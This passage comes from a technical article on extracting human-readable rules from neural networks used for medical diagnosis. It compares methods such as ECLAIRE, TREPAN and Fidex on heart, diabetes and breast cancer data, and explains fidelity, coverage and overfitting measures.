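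The program then checks each rule from the tree. If a rule covers enough patients and gets too many of them wrong, the program repeats the process on all the patients it covers, using the features the rule has not yet used. The program uses numerical measurements only when no discrete features remain, and it combines them in a weighted sum. A resulting rule might be "if the patient is male and exercise brings on chest pain, then classify by this formula for age and blood pressure". The yes-or-no conditions come first and are easy to check against a chart, and each formula applies to a clearly defined group.

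All eight features in the Pima data are numerical, so the original version would have nothing to split on and would return a single weighted sum. Yoichi Hayashi's later versions use J48graft, a decision-tree program that can also split on numerical thresholds. Grafting adds branches to a finished tree in regions with few training patients. This can improve predictions there, but those branches have the least evidence behind them.

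In 2016, Hayashi and Shonosuke Yukita combined this version with a step that selects the training patients. They reported an average accuracy of 83.8% on Pima over ten runs of tenfold cross-validation, and considerably fewer rules, with fewer conditions, than the original Re-RX.

That accuracy corresponds to about 644 of the 768 women classified correctly, 68 more than with the rule on glucose and body mass index, and it is about eight points above that of Smith and colleagues' network. Diabetes is hard for any method to forecast in these women, so such a high accuracy is a reason to check the selection step. Leaving confusing patients out of training is legitimate, but if such patients were also left out of the test groups, the accuracy would apply to an easier population than the one a clinic sees. The handling of the 374 missing insulin values could have a similar effect.

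### Why deep networks multiply the rules

The methods so far assume one hidden layer, or a few small networks in place of a single network. Extracting rules from a deep network means working through several hidden layers. DeepRED and its faster successor REM-D start at the output and work backwards, growing decision trees that describe the classes in terms of the last hidden layer. They then describe each condition in those trees in terms of the layer before, and continue until the rules refer only to the patient's measurements.

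The number of rules can grow rapidly from layer to layer. Suppose one rule has three conditions on the last hidden layer, and each condition holds in any of four situations in the layer before. Every combination needs its own rule, so one rule becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If each situation has two conditions, each of the 64 rules now has six. If each of those conditions also holds in any of four situations, going back one more layer gives 64 × 4⁶, or 262,144 rules. Many will be contradictory or redundant, but the program has to generate them before it can delete them.

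REM-D reduces the burden by using C5.0, a more efficient tree-growing program than DeepRED's C4.5, and by substituting intermediate rules as soon as it has them, which saves memory. Neither change removes the multiplication, so someone using either method on a large network has to restrict the trees severely, which makes the rules less accurate.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the multiplication with a method called ECLAIRE. It runs the training patients' data through the network and records the network's answer and the values in every hidden layer. For each layer separately, it grows a tree that predicts the network's answer from those values. For each rule in that tree, it labels every patient by whether they meet all the rule's conditions, then grows a second tree that predicts this label directly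 from the patient's measurements.

For the rule with three conditions, ECLAIRE therefore uses the second tree only to predict which patients satisfy all three. If that tree produces five rules, they replace the original rule, compared with 64 replacements otherwise. ECLAIRE adds together the rules from different layers, so three layers with 20 rules each, and five replacements per rule, would give 300 rules. With C5.0 as the tree-growing program, the worst-case running time rises in proportion to the number of layers and to the cube of the number of patients, so doubling the number of patients multiplies it by eight.

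The tradeoff is that ECLAIRE doesn't trace how the lower layers produce the hidden values, but learns that relationship from examples, as a pedagogical method would. It classifies a patient by majority vote among the rules the patient satisfies, so four rules for one class outvote three for the other. A patient who satisfies no rules gets a default class. A clinician therefore can't stop after finding one rule that applies, because the remaining rules might outvote it.

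### Results on breast cancer gene expression

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the methods on METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset with measurements of gene activity. In one task, the network was 97.9% accurate at predicting a tumour subtype that pathologists determine by staining the tissue. The table gives averages over five-fold cross-validation. "C5.0 alone" learns from the recorded labels without a network, and PedC5.0 learns only from the network's predictions.

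| Method | Accuracy | Fidelity | Number of rules | Time (seconds) | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 alone | 91.1% | – | 18 | 20 | 0.3 |
| PedC5.0 | 92.7% | 93.0% | 22 | 21 | 1.7 |
| DeepRED (with C5.0) | 92.0% | 92.3% | 4,141 | 329 | 13.3 |
| REM-D | 91.9% | 92.3% | 1,573 | 155 | 7.3 |
| ECLAIRE | 94.1% | 94.7% | 48 | 61 | 9.5 |

ECLAIRE was the most accurate of the five methods and produced 48 rules, compared with 1,573 for REM-D. A person can read 48 rules in an afternoon, but few would check 1,573. Much of the network's advantage was still lost, because the error rate rose from 2.1% for the network to 5.9% for ECLAIRE's rules. PedC5.0 came within 1.4 percentage points of ECLAIRE's accuracy with fewer than half as many rules, so using the network's internals brought only a modest gain here.

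Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe the savings in computing resources as "orders of magnitude". That fits some of their other tasks better than this one, in which ECLAIRE was about two and a half times as fast as REM-D but used 30% more memory. They also tried different limits on tree growth for each method and reported only the best rule set, so all the rule-extraction results may be somewhat optimistic. They acknowledge that this limit must be tuned carefully for each task when using ECLAIRE.

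REM-D extracted an average of 1,573 rules over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2,936. With so few runs, a spread that wide is possible only if one run produced far more rules than the others. For example, four runs could have produced one or two hundred rules each and the fifth about 7,000. Shams and colleagues, who developed REM-D, had suggested that some random starts give networks that are naturally harder to interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, including Shams, now attribute the variation to the extraction method. Decision trees change a lot when the training patients change, and REM-D multiplies those changes at every substitution.

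ECLAIRE's results support the newer explanation, since the number of rules varied much less, with a standard deviation of 15. But the rules themselves may still be unstable, because five runs could each produce about 48 rules that use different genes. To judge stability, a clinician would need to know how often the same genes and similar thresholds recurred across runs.

The second METABRIC task was to predict the tumour's type from its appearance under the microscope. Accuracy is misleading here because 91.3% of the tumours belong to one class, so always predicting that class is more accurate than ECLAIRE (88.9%), REM-D (89.4%) and even the network (91.2%). AUC is more informative. It was 0.88 for the network, 0.77 for ECLAIRE's 30 rules and 0.75 for REM-D's 71, so most of the loss came from converting the network into rules rather than from the choice of method.

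An artificial task shows when the hidden layers help most. Each case had ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and belonged to the positive class if exactly one of the first two was above 0.5. Neither number is informative by itself, so C5.0 found no rules, whether it was trained on the data or on the network's predictions. ECLAIRE reached 91.8% with 87 rules in about four seconds, while REM-D reached 88.4% with 3,337 rules in nearly two minutes. Two rules could describe the pattern perfectly, so even the best of these methods can recover a pattern without expressing it in a form that a reader would recognise.

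ECLAIRE remained usable on larger problems where the older methods struggled. On 130,065 particle-physics records and a network with five hidden layers, it took about 49 minutes to produce 1,485 rules that were 91.4% accurate. C5.0 alone produced 114 rules that were 91.7% accurate in under 90 seconds. On a task with 26 classes, one for each letter of the alphabet, the network was 95% accurate, ECLAIRE 55.7%, and REM-D 4.2%, barely better than guessing. Rules extracted from a network that chooses among dozens of diseases could be similarly inaccurate, because few patients would satisfy any one intermediate rule, leaving the trees few examples to learn from.

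Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that extracting rules from only half of the patients in the training set roughly halved both the extraction time and the number of rules, while fidelity fell by no more than half a percentage point. For a clinician, having half as many rules would usually be worth that loss, as long as the new disagreements between the rules and the network don't involve seriously ill patients.

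### Networks that are formulas

Leandro takes the idea behind C-MLP2LN further, so that a finished network can be a logical formula instead of something a formula approximates. He uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value anywhere from 0 to 1. Its basic operations are simple arithmetic:

- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)

A unit that adds its inputs and limits the total to between 0 and 1 can perform these operations exactly. With two weights of 1 and a bias of −1, it computes "x and y"; with a bias of 0, it computes "x or y". If training brings every weight to −1, 0 or 1 and every bias to a suitable whole number, a researcher can read the formula directly from the network, and the formula has 100% fidelity. Some units have combinations of weights that match no single operation, so Leandro searches for the closest formula.

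One network trained on the Cleveland heart data used only five of its 22 inputs. Written as arithmetic, its formula is short enough to work through by hand:

low risk = max(0, 1 − blood pressure − ST depression − vessels)

reserve = max(0, maximum heart rate − vessels − code 4)

disease = max(0, 1 − low risk − reserve)

ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise, "vessels" is the feature ca, and "code 4" is 1 for patients with that chest pain code and 0 for everyone else. The other values are rescaled from 0 to 1. The formula predicts disease when the result is above 0.5. In Leandro's example of a healthy patient, blood pressure is 0.27, maximum heart rate is 0.79 and the rest are 0. Low risk is 0.73 and reserve is 0.79, so the result for disease is 0.

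The formula shows behaviour that the list of features doesn't. For a patient with code 4, which means typical angina once the reversed labels are corrected, reserve is always 0. The formula then predicts disease whenever the rescaled values for blood pressure, ST depression and vessels add up to more than 0.5. Two calcified vessels alone are enough, and so is a resting blood pressure above roughly 147, halfway between the lowest and highest values in the file. A cardiologist may well accept the first and question the second, but to check either she has to convert the rescaled values back into ordinary units.

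Leandro reports an accuracy of 85.0% on test patients, with a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 83.3%. He counts 61 patients, but the percentages fit 60, with 21 of 24 ill patients and 30 of 36 healthy ones classified correctly. With either count, the accuracy is close to the 85.5% of Duch's rules for the same dataset, and the margin of error is about nine points.

This formula comes from a single highlighted run. Over ten runs, Leandro's three training methods averaged 57.0%, 60.0% and 60.7%, about what a rule that called everyone healthy would score. The method that produced the formula scored 60.0% in every run, so the 85% run can't have been one of those ten unless the table is wrong. On the Ljubljana recurrence data, one method never reached whole-number weights in ten runs, another always predicted the more common outcome, and the third averaged 57.2%, six points below what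 always predicting that outcome would score.

Leandro attributes the constant answers to a penalty that removes useful weights before the network has settled. His formula for attracting weights to whole numbers, w² × (1 − w²), may also contribute. It is zero at −1, 0 and 1, but becomes negative beyond 1 and keeps falling, so it pushes weights past 1 instead of holding them there. The published procedure cuts these weights back to 1 only after training has finished. The C-MLP2LN term is also zero at −1, 0 and 1, but its squared factors make it rise on both sides of each value.

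## Extracting rules by querying the network

Working through a network's hidden units is slow for large networks, and it is impossible when a hospital can run a network but can't inspect its weights. Pedagogical methods need only the network's answers. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run the training patients through the network and replace each recorded diagnosis with the network's answer.
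2. Generate extra, artificial patients.
3. Run these through the network as well, and label them with its answers.
4. Fit a decision tree or a set of rules to all the labelled cases.

The first step replaces each patient's diagnosis with the network's classification, because the rules are supposed to reproduce what the network does, including its mistakes. If a patient had heart disease but the network classified her as healthy, her label becomes "healthy".

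The simplest pedagogical method uses no artificial patients. A researcher relabels the training patients with the network's predictions, then runs CART or another ordinary tree-growing program on them. PedC5.0, one of the methods in the METABRIC comparison, works this way. The surrogate is built entirely from real patients, but there may be too few of them. Tenfold cross-validation on the Cleveland heart data leaves about 273 patients for training. After four levels of even splits, each branch has only about 17 patients, and a threshold chosen from so few is unreliable. Artificial patients solve this problem because the network can label thousands of them in seconds, whereas a real label in the Cleveland data required an X-ray of the heart's arteries.

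### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN, the method of Craven and Shavlik, generates new cases separately for each node, the point in a tree where a test divides the patients. It starts with a single node containing everyone and repeatedly expands the node with the highest value of

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the share of cases that arrive at a node, and fidelity is the share of those cases where the tree and the network agree. Suppose 40% of cases reach one node, with a fidelity of 95%, and 10% reach another, with a fidelity of 70%. Multiplying each node's reach by its rate of disagreement gives priorities of 0.02 and 0.03, so TREPAN expands the second node first, because the tree and network disagree on more cases there. If the user stops the program early, the tree already covers the most important distinctions.

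To test a node properly, TREPAN needs cases that would reach it. If the path to the node requires a maximum heart rate above 150 and no angina during exercise, every new case must meet both conditions. The program draws each remaining measurement separately from its distribution in the training data. For a yes-or-no finding, it uses the observed frequency. For a number such as blood pressure, it in effect picks a real patient's value at random and adds a little noise.

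When a path includes an M-of-N test, TREPAN must also choose which conditions to enforce. For example, if a case must meet at least one of two conditions that would hold by chance in 1/3 and 1/2 of cases, TREPAN enforces the first with probability 2/5 or the second with probability 3/5, in proportion to how common they are. It never uses the same measurement in two M-of-N tests on one path, because finding a case that satisfies both tests could then become a hard search problem. This restriction also makes the tree easier to read.

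TREPAN considered at least 1,000 cases, real and artificial, before choosing each split in Craven and Shavlik's experiments. It looks for the test that most reduces uncertainty about the network's answer. If a share p of the cases in a group are "ill", the uncertainty in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 when the group is evenly divided and 0 when all the answers are the same. Suppose the network classifies 500 of 1,000 cases as ill, and a single condition separates them into one group of 500 with 400 ill and another with 100 ill. The uncertainty in each group is 0.72, so the condition gains 0.28 bits. (The published version also adjusts the gain for the sizes of the groups, which makes no difference when they are equal.)

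The program then tries to improve the best single condition by turning it into an M-of-N test. It can add a condition and leave M unchanged, which makes the test easier to pass, or add a condition and raise M by one, which makes it harder. For example, it can change "2 of {a, b}" to "2 of {a, b, c}" or "3 of {a, b, c}". If a change produced groups with 450 and 50 ill, the gain would rise to 0.53 bits and the program would keep the change.

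A node becomes a leaf, with a final class, when nearly all the cases that reach it get the same answer. Craven and Shavlik required 95% confidence that at least 95% of such cases would. When every case so far has had the same answer, the number of cases needed is

m = z²(1 − ε)/ε

where ε is the tolerated share of exceptions and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With ε = 0.05, this gives 52 cases. That is a loose standard for a leaf labelled "healthy". If 2,000 patients reached it, the network could classify up to 100 of them as ill without violating the limit. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the requirement to 268 cases, which costs almost nothing when the network supplies the labels.

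The user also sets a maximum tree size, which was 15 tests in these experiments. The resulting trees gave the same answer as their networks for 94.1% of held-out Cleveland patients.

### Reading a TREPAN tree

One tree that Craven extracted from a Cleveland network starts by classifying a patient as healthy if at least four of these ten conditions hold:

- the chest pain code is "typical angina"
- the chest pain code is "non-anginal pain"
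- the ST segment of the heart trace slopes down at peak exercise
- the ST segment slopes up at peak exercise
- exercise does not bring on angina
- the patient is female
- fasting blood sugar is above 120
- the resting heart trace is normal
- no major vessel shows calcium
- the thallium scan is normal

Everyone else goes on to further tests, starting with the thallium scan. A patient can't have both pain codes or both slopes, but 155 different sets of four conditions can still trigger the rule. A clinician can apply the rule to one patient by counting the conditions that patient meets, but can't easily picture the whole group it describes.

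The first condition seems to make typical angina a sign of health because the labels are reversed. In Pattabhi's correction, the code documented as typical angina means no pain. High blood sugar is harder to explain. The network may rely on it, or the search may have added it for a very small gain. Craven's later version of TREPAN adds a condition only if it makes a statistically significant difference, but with thousands of generated cases, even a medically trivial difference can be statistically significant.

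REFNE, a method for ensembles (groups of networks that decide together), produces simpler rules. According to *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025), by Guido Bologna and his colleagues, REFNE uses the trained ensemble to generate additional cases, divides numerical measurements into bands and allows at most three conditions per rule. A clinician can check such a rule quickly. But REFNE can't express the Cleveland test, because each of the 155 combinations needs four conditions.

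### Patients who could not exist

Drawing each measurement separately can produce impossible patients. With the Pima data, it could create a 21-year-old woman who has had 17 pregnancies. With the Wisconsin Diagnostic data, it could create a cell nucleus with a perimeter of 60 units and an area of 1,000 square units, although a shape with that perimeter can have an area of at most 60²/4π, or about 286 square units.

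The network will classify these cases like any others, although no diagnosis has ever tested its answers there. They can then distort the rules for real patients. Suppose 300 of 1,000 generated cases are impossible and a program has to choose between two splits:

| | Agreement on 700 possible cases | Agreement on 300 impossible cases | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 630 (90%) | 180 (60%) | 810 |
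| Split B | 588 (84%) | 255 (85%) | 843 |

A program that maximises total agreement chooses B, although A does better on realistic patients. B also looks better if the researcher measures fidelity on generated cases. Craven and Shavlik avoided this measurement error by using real patients held out of training.

TREPAN reduces the problem by re-estimating the distributions at a node when the training patients there differ significantly from those higher up. After a split on age, for instance, it can draw blood pressures typical of older patients. Craven found that re-estimating made almost no difference to fidelity. Using realistic distributions in the first place mattered more, since fidelity on the Cleveland data fell considerably when he drew every value in a measurement's range with equal probability.

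He also tried removing the artificial cases. On the Cleveland data, larger trees then often had lower fidelity than smaller ones, so the extra cases had helped. But with a network ensemble for diagnosing telephone faults, removing them raised fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%, probably because many of the measurements depended on one another and drawing each one separately broke those connections. Medical measurements often depend on one another too, so a researcher should try both versions and compare them on real patients.

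Hospitals can also query the network with their many records of patients whose diagnosis nobody has confirmed. These records are useless for ordinary training, but they work as queries because the network supplies the label. They come from real patients, so their combinations of measurements are realistic. Artificial cases would then be needed mainly for rare combinations, and a clinician could help write limits that exclude impossible ones.

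### Evolving rules from random patients

A recent experiment shows how much using random patients can worsen the results. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes a method that treats the network as a black box and searches for rules by artificial evolution. It is unrelated to the 1995 system of the same name.

The program starts with 100 rule sets and scores each by how often it gives the same answer as the network. It combines parts of the better sets and makes random changes, such as moving a threshold or deleting a rule, then repeats this for 200 generations. It discards changes that produce contradictions, such as "age below 20 and age above 30". When several rules apply to a patient, the program adds up the rules' weights for each class and chooses the class with the higher total. An ELSE rule classifies patients to whom no other rule applies.

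Rule sets evolved only for agreement with the network became very long, averaging 64 conditions on Wisconsin Diagnostic in the version with the most training data. Kodavanti and colleagues then made brevity a second goal, keeping rule sets that no other set beat on both agreement and length. The average fell to 2.5 conditions, while accuracy on similar new patients rose slightly, from 89.9% to 91.8%, so most of the 64 conditions had contributed nothing useful. Wisconsin Diagnostic is an easy dataset, however. On the CDC diabetes survey, the shorter sets still had about ten conditions.

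For the test with random patients, the researchers assumed that the original data were no longer available. They drew each measurement at random between its lowest and highest values, then evolved new rules from the network's outputs. Accuracy on real patients fell in 17 of 18 comparisons across three datasets and stayed the same in the other. The largest drop was on Wisconsin Diagnostic, from 89.9% to 82.4%. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rules were copying the network in regions where it had little training data and was often wrong. The researchers also generated only as many random patients as the original dataset had, so for Wisconsin Diagnostic, 569 random patients had to cover the ranges of 30 measurements. More queries might have recovered some of the lost accuracy with little extra computation.

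The rules were sometimes more accurate than the network on patients with extreme measurements, whom the researchers had left out of its training. In one breast cancer test, the rules were 90.9% accurate on these patients and the network was 75.9% accurate. That gap favours replacing the network with the rules, but it also means that the two disagree on at least 15% of these patients, so the rules explain the network's behaviour poorly where it is least reliable. In another test, with fewer patients left out, the network was more accurate on the extreme cases, at 98.7% against 93.3% for the rules.

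### One patient at a time: Fidex

Bologna's group instead builds rules from real patients' data. Their program Fidex explains the network's answer for one patient, and FidexGlo combines many such explanations into one rule set for all patients.

Fidex first needs a list of places where the network's answer can change. A special first layer guarantees this list by rounding each measurement to one of a fixed set of steps. In a common version, the steps cover five standard deviations on either side of the average. If average glucose is 120 with a standard deviation of 30, using 100 steps puts the possible thresholds 3 units apart, at 147, 150, 153 and so on. The rest of the network can't distinguish two women whose glucose values fall on the same step, so a rule never needs a threshold between those values. Fidex is not purely pedagogical, because it relies on the design of this layer, but it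 ignores the weights in all the others.

The program then grows a rule for the chosen patient:

1. Start with no conditions, so that the rule covers every training patient.
2. Try each available threshold on each measurement, keeping the side on which the chosen patient lies.
3. Add the condition that most increases fidelity, meaning here the share of covered patients who get the same answer from the network as the chosen patient.
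4. Repeat until fidelity reaches a target or the rule reaches its maximum length.

Suppose the network classifies 40 of 100 training patients as diabetic, including the chosen one. With no conditions, the rule covers all 100 patients and has a fidelity of 40%. Adding "glucose above 150" leaves 30 patients, 24 of them classified as diabetic, so fidelity rises to 80%. Adding "body mass index above 33" leaves 18, all classified as diabetic, and Fidex stops. The rule describes a group of patients that the network classifies the same way, which is more informative than a list of the chosen patient's most important measurements.

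Coverage needs as much attention as fidelity, because a rule with enough conditions can reach 100% fidelity by covering only the patient it is meant to explain. Fidex never reconsiders an earlier condition, and to save time it can skip a random share of the measurements and thresholds, so running it twice on the same patient may give two different rules. A clinician who saw both would need to know that each describes the network correctly for the patients it covers.

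FidexGlo runs Fidex once for every training patient, so 500 patients produce 500 rules. It then ranks the rules by coverage and selects from the top until the selected rules cover every training patient. Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues state in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* that the selected rules have 100% fidelity on the training data. This follows from how the rules are built, so only their fidelity on new patients is informative.

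That fidelity figure also includes patients whom no rule covers, because Boutay and colleagues count these cases as agreement with the network. Suppose 10% of new patients have no rule, and the rules match the network for 95% of the others. The reported fidelity would be 10% + 85.5% = 95.5%, but only 85.5% of patients would have a rule that gives the network's answer. There is no explanation for the uncovered patients unless someone runs Fidex again for each of them.

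Bologna's group found FidexGlo competitive with other methods in rule complexity, fidelity and accuracy on three tabular benchmark problems. They applied it to ensembles of neural networks, ensembles of decision trees, and support vector machines, another type of classifier. They then moved on to images, where rules are much harder to read.

### When the inputs are pixels

Many explanations of image networks are heat maps, which colour the areas that most affected the result. Bologna's group argues that a heat map may not distinguish one diagnosis from another. For example, it will highlight a mole whether or not the network diagnoses melanoma, whereas a rule has to specify what differs between the two diagnoses.

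Nobody can interpret rules about single pixels, so Boutay and colleagues used small patches. A first network estimates the probability of each class from one patch, usually 7 by 7 pixels. A second network combines these probabilities with the original image, and the rules describe the second network's answers. A condition in a rule might be that the probability of "cat" for the patch in a certain position is above 0.3. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 484 overlapping patches, so with ten classes the second network receives 4,840 probabilities in addition to the 784 pixels.

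The researchers tested this on handwritten digits, photographs of everyday objects and facial expressions. The second network was about as accurate as a standard image network, but the rule sets for digits and objects were large, and they grew as the images became more varied. A cat can appear anywhere in a photograph and at any angle, so each arrangement may need its own rule. Chest X-rays vary less in layout, because the heart is always in roughly the same place. Still, a statement such as "this patch looks 80% like pneumonia" doesn't explain why the patch looks that way.

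Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024), in *From explanation to intervention*, gave the conditions anatomical names. They trained an image network on 400 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pleural effusion, an abnormal build-up of fluid around the lungs. The network's last image-processing layer has 512 filters, each of which responds to a visual pattern. For every X-ray, the researchers recorded each filter as "on" if its total response was above its average for the training images, and "off" otherwise. They fitted a decision tree to predict the network's answer from these on-or-off values. The method is decompositional because the tree's inputs come from inside the network, but the last step is the same as in a CART surrogate.

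To interpret the filters, the team trained another program to locate nine anatomical regions, such as the outline of the heart. They named a filter after a region if it responded mainly to that region in at least 70% of the images. One resulting rule classifies the patient as healthy if the filter for the upper mediastinum, the area between the lungs above the heart, is on and a filter for the heart's outline is off. The researchers looked at the images and found that the heart filter tends to turn on when fluid obscures the edge of the heart, a sign radiologists already use.

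The first set of rules used five filters and matched the network on 98.2% of images. An experienced clinician rejected three of the filters. One had no clear anatomical meaning, and two responded to the right collarbone, although the fluid normally collects low in the chest. The team replaced them with filters for the left and right hilum, where blood vessels and airways enter the lungs. Agreement with the network fell only to 97.0%, sensitivity stayed at 93.0% and specificity rose from 96.0% to 96.5%. These percentages are possible with the 400 training images but not with the 80 validation images, so they measure how well the rules reclassify the training images.

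Ngan and colleagues present the edited rules as more clinically relevant, but editing the rules did not change the network. They note that the collarbone may reveal how the patient was positioned for the X-ray. If sicker patients were more often X-rayed in bed, the network could be using position as a shortcut, and removing the collarbone from the rules would hide this. The network also relies on filters without anatomical names. When the researchers switched off every named filter, its accuracy fell only from 96.2% to 93.0%. The edited rules might make a reasonable replacement for the network, but if a hospital kept using the network, the rules would show clinicians only part of how it works.

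### Translating a network's internal features

Networks that take ordinary clinical measurements also convert them into unnamed internal numbers. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues look for rules among these numbers, then translate the rules back into clinical measurements. They use a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, adapted to tables of patient data. It condenses each patient's measurements into a list of 16 to 128 numbers. A decision tree learns to predict the recorded outcome from that list, giving rules such as "if number 12 is at most 0.15 and number 1 is above 0.33, then disease".

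To translate such a rule, the program estimates in two ways which measurements most affect the rule's internal numbers. It calculates how much each number changes when a measurement changes slightly, and it looks at the weight the transformer gives each measurement when combining them. The program then fits a small decision tree to the five highest-ranked measurements, with at most two conditions per rule, to predict which patients satisfy the internal rule.

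On the Cleveland data, the internal rules scored 0.985 on average, measured as the mean of sensitivity and specificity (the paper calls this AUROC, which usually means a different measure). After translation, they scored 0.717, not much better than the 0.675 of rules learned directly from the measurements. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues explain that two conditions can't reproduce a pattern spread over many measurements. They also advise caution about the 0.985, because the network had only about 180 training patients and the result comes from a single random split. That caution is justified, since other networks and rules for these data are usually right about 85% of the time.

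A fall from 0.985 to 0.717 means the internal rule and its translation disagree about at least a quarter of the patients. For cases like this, the researchers suggest flagging patients with the internal rule and showing the more readable translation beside it. A clinician would then often see an explanation that doesn't match the flag.

Another problem with the published Cleveland example is that it predicts disease if maximum heart rate is above 149 and ST depression is at most 1.4, although both conditions normally point to a healthy heart. Someone may have reversed the outcome labels, as in the popular Kaggle copy, or the rule may have been misprinted, but we can't tell which from the score.

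On most of the other datasets, translation raised the score. Of 80 rules, 67 scored higher after translation, and the average on Pima rose from 0.610 to 0.779. A faithful translation would have scored about the same as the original, so these are better understood as new rules found with the help of the network. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues similarly describe the translated rules as independently trained trees. Such rules may be useful for diagnosis, but they are weak evidence about how the network reaches its answers.

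### Language models and their stated reasons

The strongest diagnostic systems of 2026 are built on language models and give their reasons in plain English. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI described a study it had published in *Science*. Its system MAI-DxO, which asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases drawn from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. Rule extraction might seem unnecessary for a system that can explain its diagnoses.

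However, a stated reason differs from an extracted rule. It is another output of the same model, produced for one case, and it may not match the computation behind the diagnosis. Suppose a model diagnoses a blood clot in the lung and cites the patient's swollen calf. The statement doesn't specify how swollen a calf has to be, or what the diagnosis would be for the next patient with the same swelling. An extracted rule specifies both, so a researcher can count how often it agrees with the model. Querying can also test a stated reason. If the model gives the same diagnosis after someone deletes the swollen calf from the record, the swelling was not necessary for the diagnosis.

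Language models can also write diagnostic rules on request. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the training portion of the UCI heart disease data and had them produce if-then rules, which the researchers converted into a program by hand and tested on held-out patients. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) also uses a language model to help build executable clinical rules. Clinicians can read and test such rules like any others, but the rules may not match how the same models would diagnose a patient directly. Checking this would require having each model diagnose the test patients one by one and measuring the fidelity of its rules to those diagnoses. The heart data have also been public for decades, so the models may have encountered the test patients during their original training.

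Researchers have extracted rules from language models for narrower tasks. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models given extra training to sort texts into two classes. Their method finds variables inside the model that correspond to words, then learns rules from those variables to reproduce the model's decisions. Across six tasks, average fidelity (how often the rules matched the model) was 76.7% with one variable and 88.8% with 16. A smaller program can estimate the variables from the text, so the rules can also run without the original model.

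Extending this to a system such as MAI-DxO would be much harder, and no one appears to have published such an extraction. J-Miner's rules separate two classes, whereas a diagnostic system chooses among many diseases and decides which facts to collect. At TREPAN's setting of 1,000 cases per split, a tree with 15 tests could also require up to 15,000 complete simulated consultations, and someone would have to make sure that the simulated patients were medically possible.

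## Testing the rules against the network and against simpler models

Rules extracted from a network's weights or from its outputs need to be tested. Some tests compare the rules' diagnoses with the network's or with the recorded ones. Others compare the rules with readable models trained directly on the patient data, because if those models do just as well, the network was unnecessary.

### The basic measures

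For N test patients and a set of R rules, the usual measures are:

- accuracy = (patients whose recorded diagnosis the rules give) / N
- fidelity = (patients for whom the rules and the network give the same answer) / N
- coverage = (patients who meet the conditions of at least one rule) / N
- rule count = R
- average rule length = (total number of conditions in all the rules) / R

Researchers use the number of rules and their average length to measure how easy the rules are to understand. Three rules with one, two and three conditions, for example, have an average length of 2. Both measures depend on how the researcher counts, since an M-of-N rule counts as one rule however many combinations of conditions it stands for. Coverage depends on whether the researcher includes the ELSE rule, which brings the coverage of any rule set to 100%, so the figure is informative only when calculated without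 it.

### How high fidelity can hide missed illness

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, and a network that classifies 900 of the 1,000 correctly. Rules with 95% fidelity disagree with this network about 50 patients. When there are only two classes, either the rules or the network must be right about each of those 50. If the rules are right about g of them and the network about the other 50 − g, then

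rules' accuracy = (900 + g − (50 − g)) / 1,000

If all 50 disagreements are among the network's 100 errors, g is 50 and the rules are 95% accurate. If all 50 are patients the network classified correctly, g is 0 and the rules are 85% accurate. The rules' accuracy can differ from the network's by at most 1 − fidelity.

Readable rules that are five percentage points less accurate than the network can miss most of the ill patients it detects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the network detects 80 of them and raises 80 false alarms. The rules disagree with the network on 50 patients, all of them ill patients that the network detected. Accuracy then falls only from 90% to 85%, but the number of ill patients detected falls from 80 to 30.

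| | Network | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Healthy patients called ill | 80 of 900 | 80 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Fidelity | – | 95% |

The rules now miss 70% of the ill patients. A researcher can detect this by calculating fidelity separately for the patients the network classifies as healthy and those it classifies as ill. The rules agree with all 840 "healthy" classifications but with only 110 of the 160 "ill" ones, or 69%. Accuracy alone can also mislead. A set containing only the ELSE rule "healthy" would be 90% accurate, the same as the network, and would have 84% fidelity.

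### Can a simple rule overfit?

Many older papers report only reclassification accuracy, for practical reasons. Holding out a tenth of the 155 hepatitis patients leaves a test group with about three deaths. Cross-validation also produces a different set of rules each time, but the authors wanted to publish one set and state how well it worked.

In 2000, Duch and colleagues gave the further reason that very simple rules cannot overfit, meaning they cannot fit the chance features of one group of patients. A rule with two thresholds has too few adjustable values to match the details of individual patients.

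An imaginary dataset shows where this argument fails. Suppose a researcher has 100 patients, half of them ill, and 30 measurements unrelated to the illness. The researcher splits each measurement at its median and calls one side ill. Each rule will be right for about 50 patients, with a standard deviation of about 5. But if the researcher can choose which side to call ill, the best of the 30 rules will typically be right for about 62. That rule has a single condition and a reclassification accuracy of 62%, but it will be right for only half of new patients. With 1,000 patients, the best rule would score only about 54%, so its reclassification accuracy would be much less misleading.

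The danger therefore depends on how many rules the search could have chosen, as well as on how simple the chosen rule is. If the search picks from K possible rules using n patients, then with 95% probability none of the K has a reclassification accuracy that exceeds its accuracy on new patients by more than

√( ln(K / 0.05) / 2n )

The breast cancer rule "clump thickness at least 7 or bare nuclei at least 6" is one of 2,916 rules of the same form, since there are 36 pairs of scores and nine possible thresholds for each score. With 699 patients, the worst-case limit on the excess is 8.9 percentage points. The real excess is probably far smaller, because many of the rules are nearly identical. With 155 patients, the limit would be 18.8 points.

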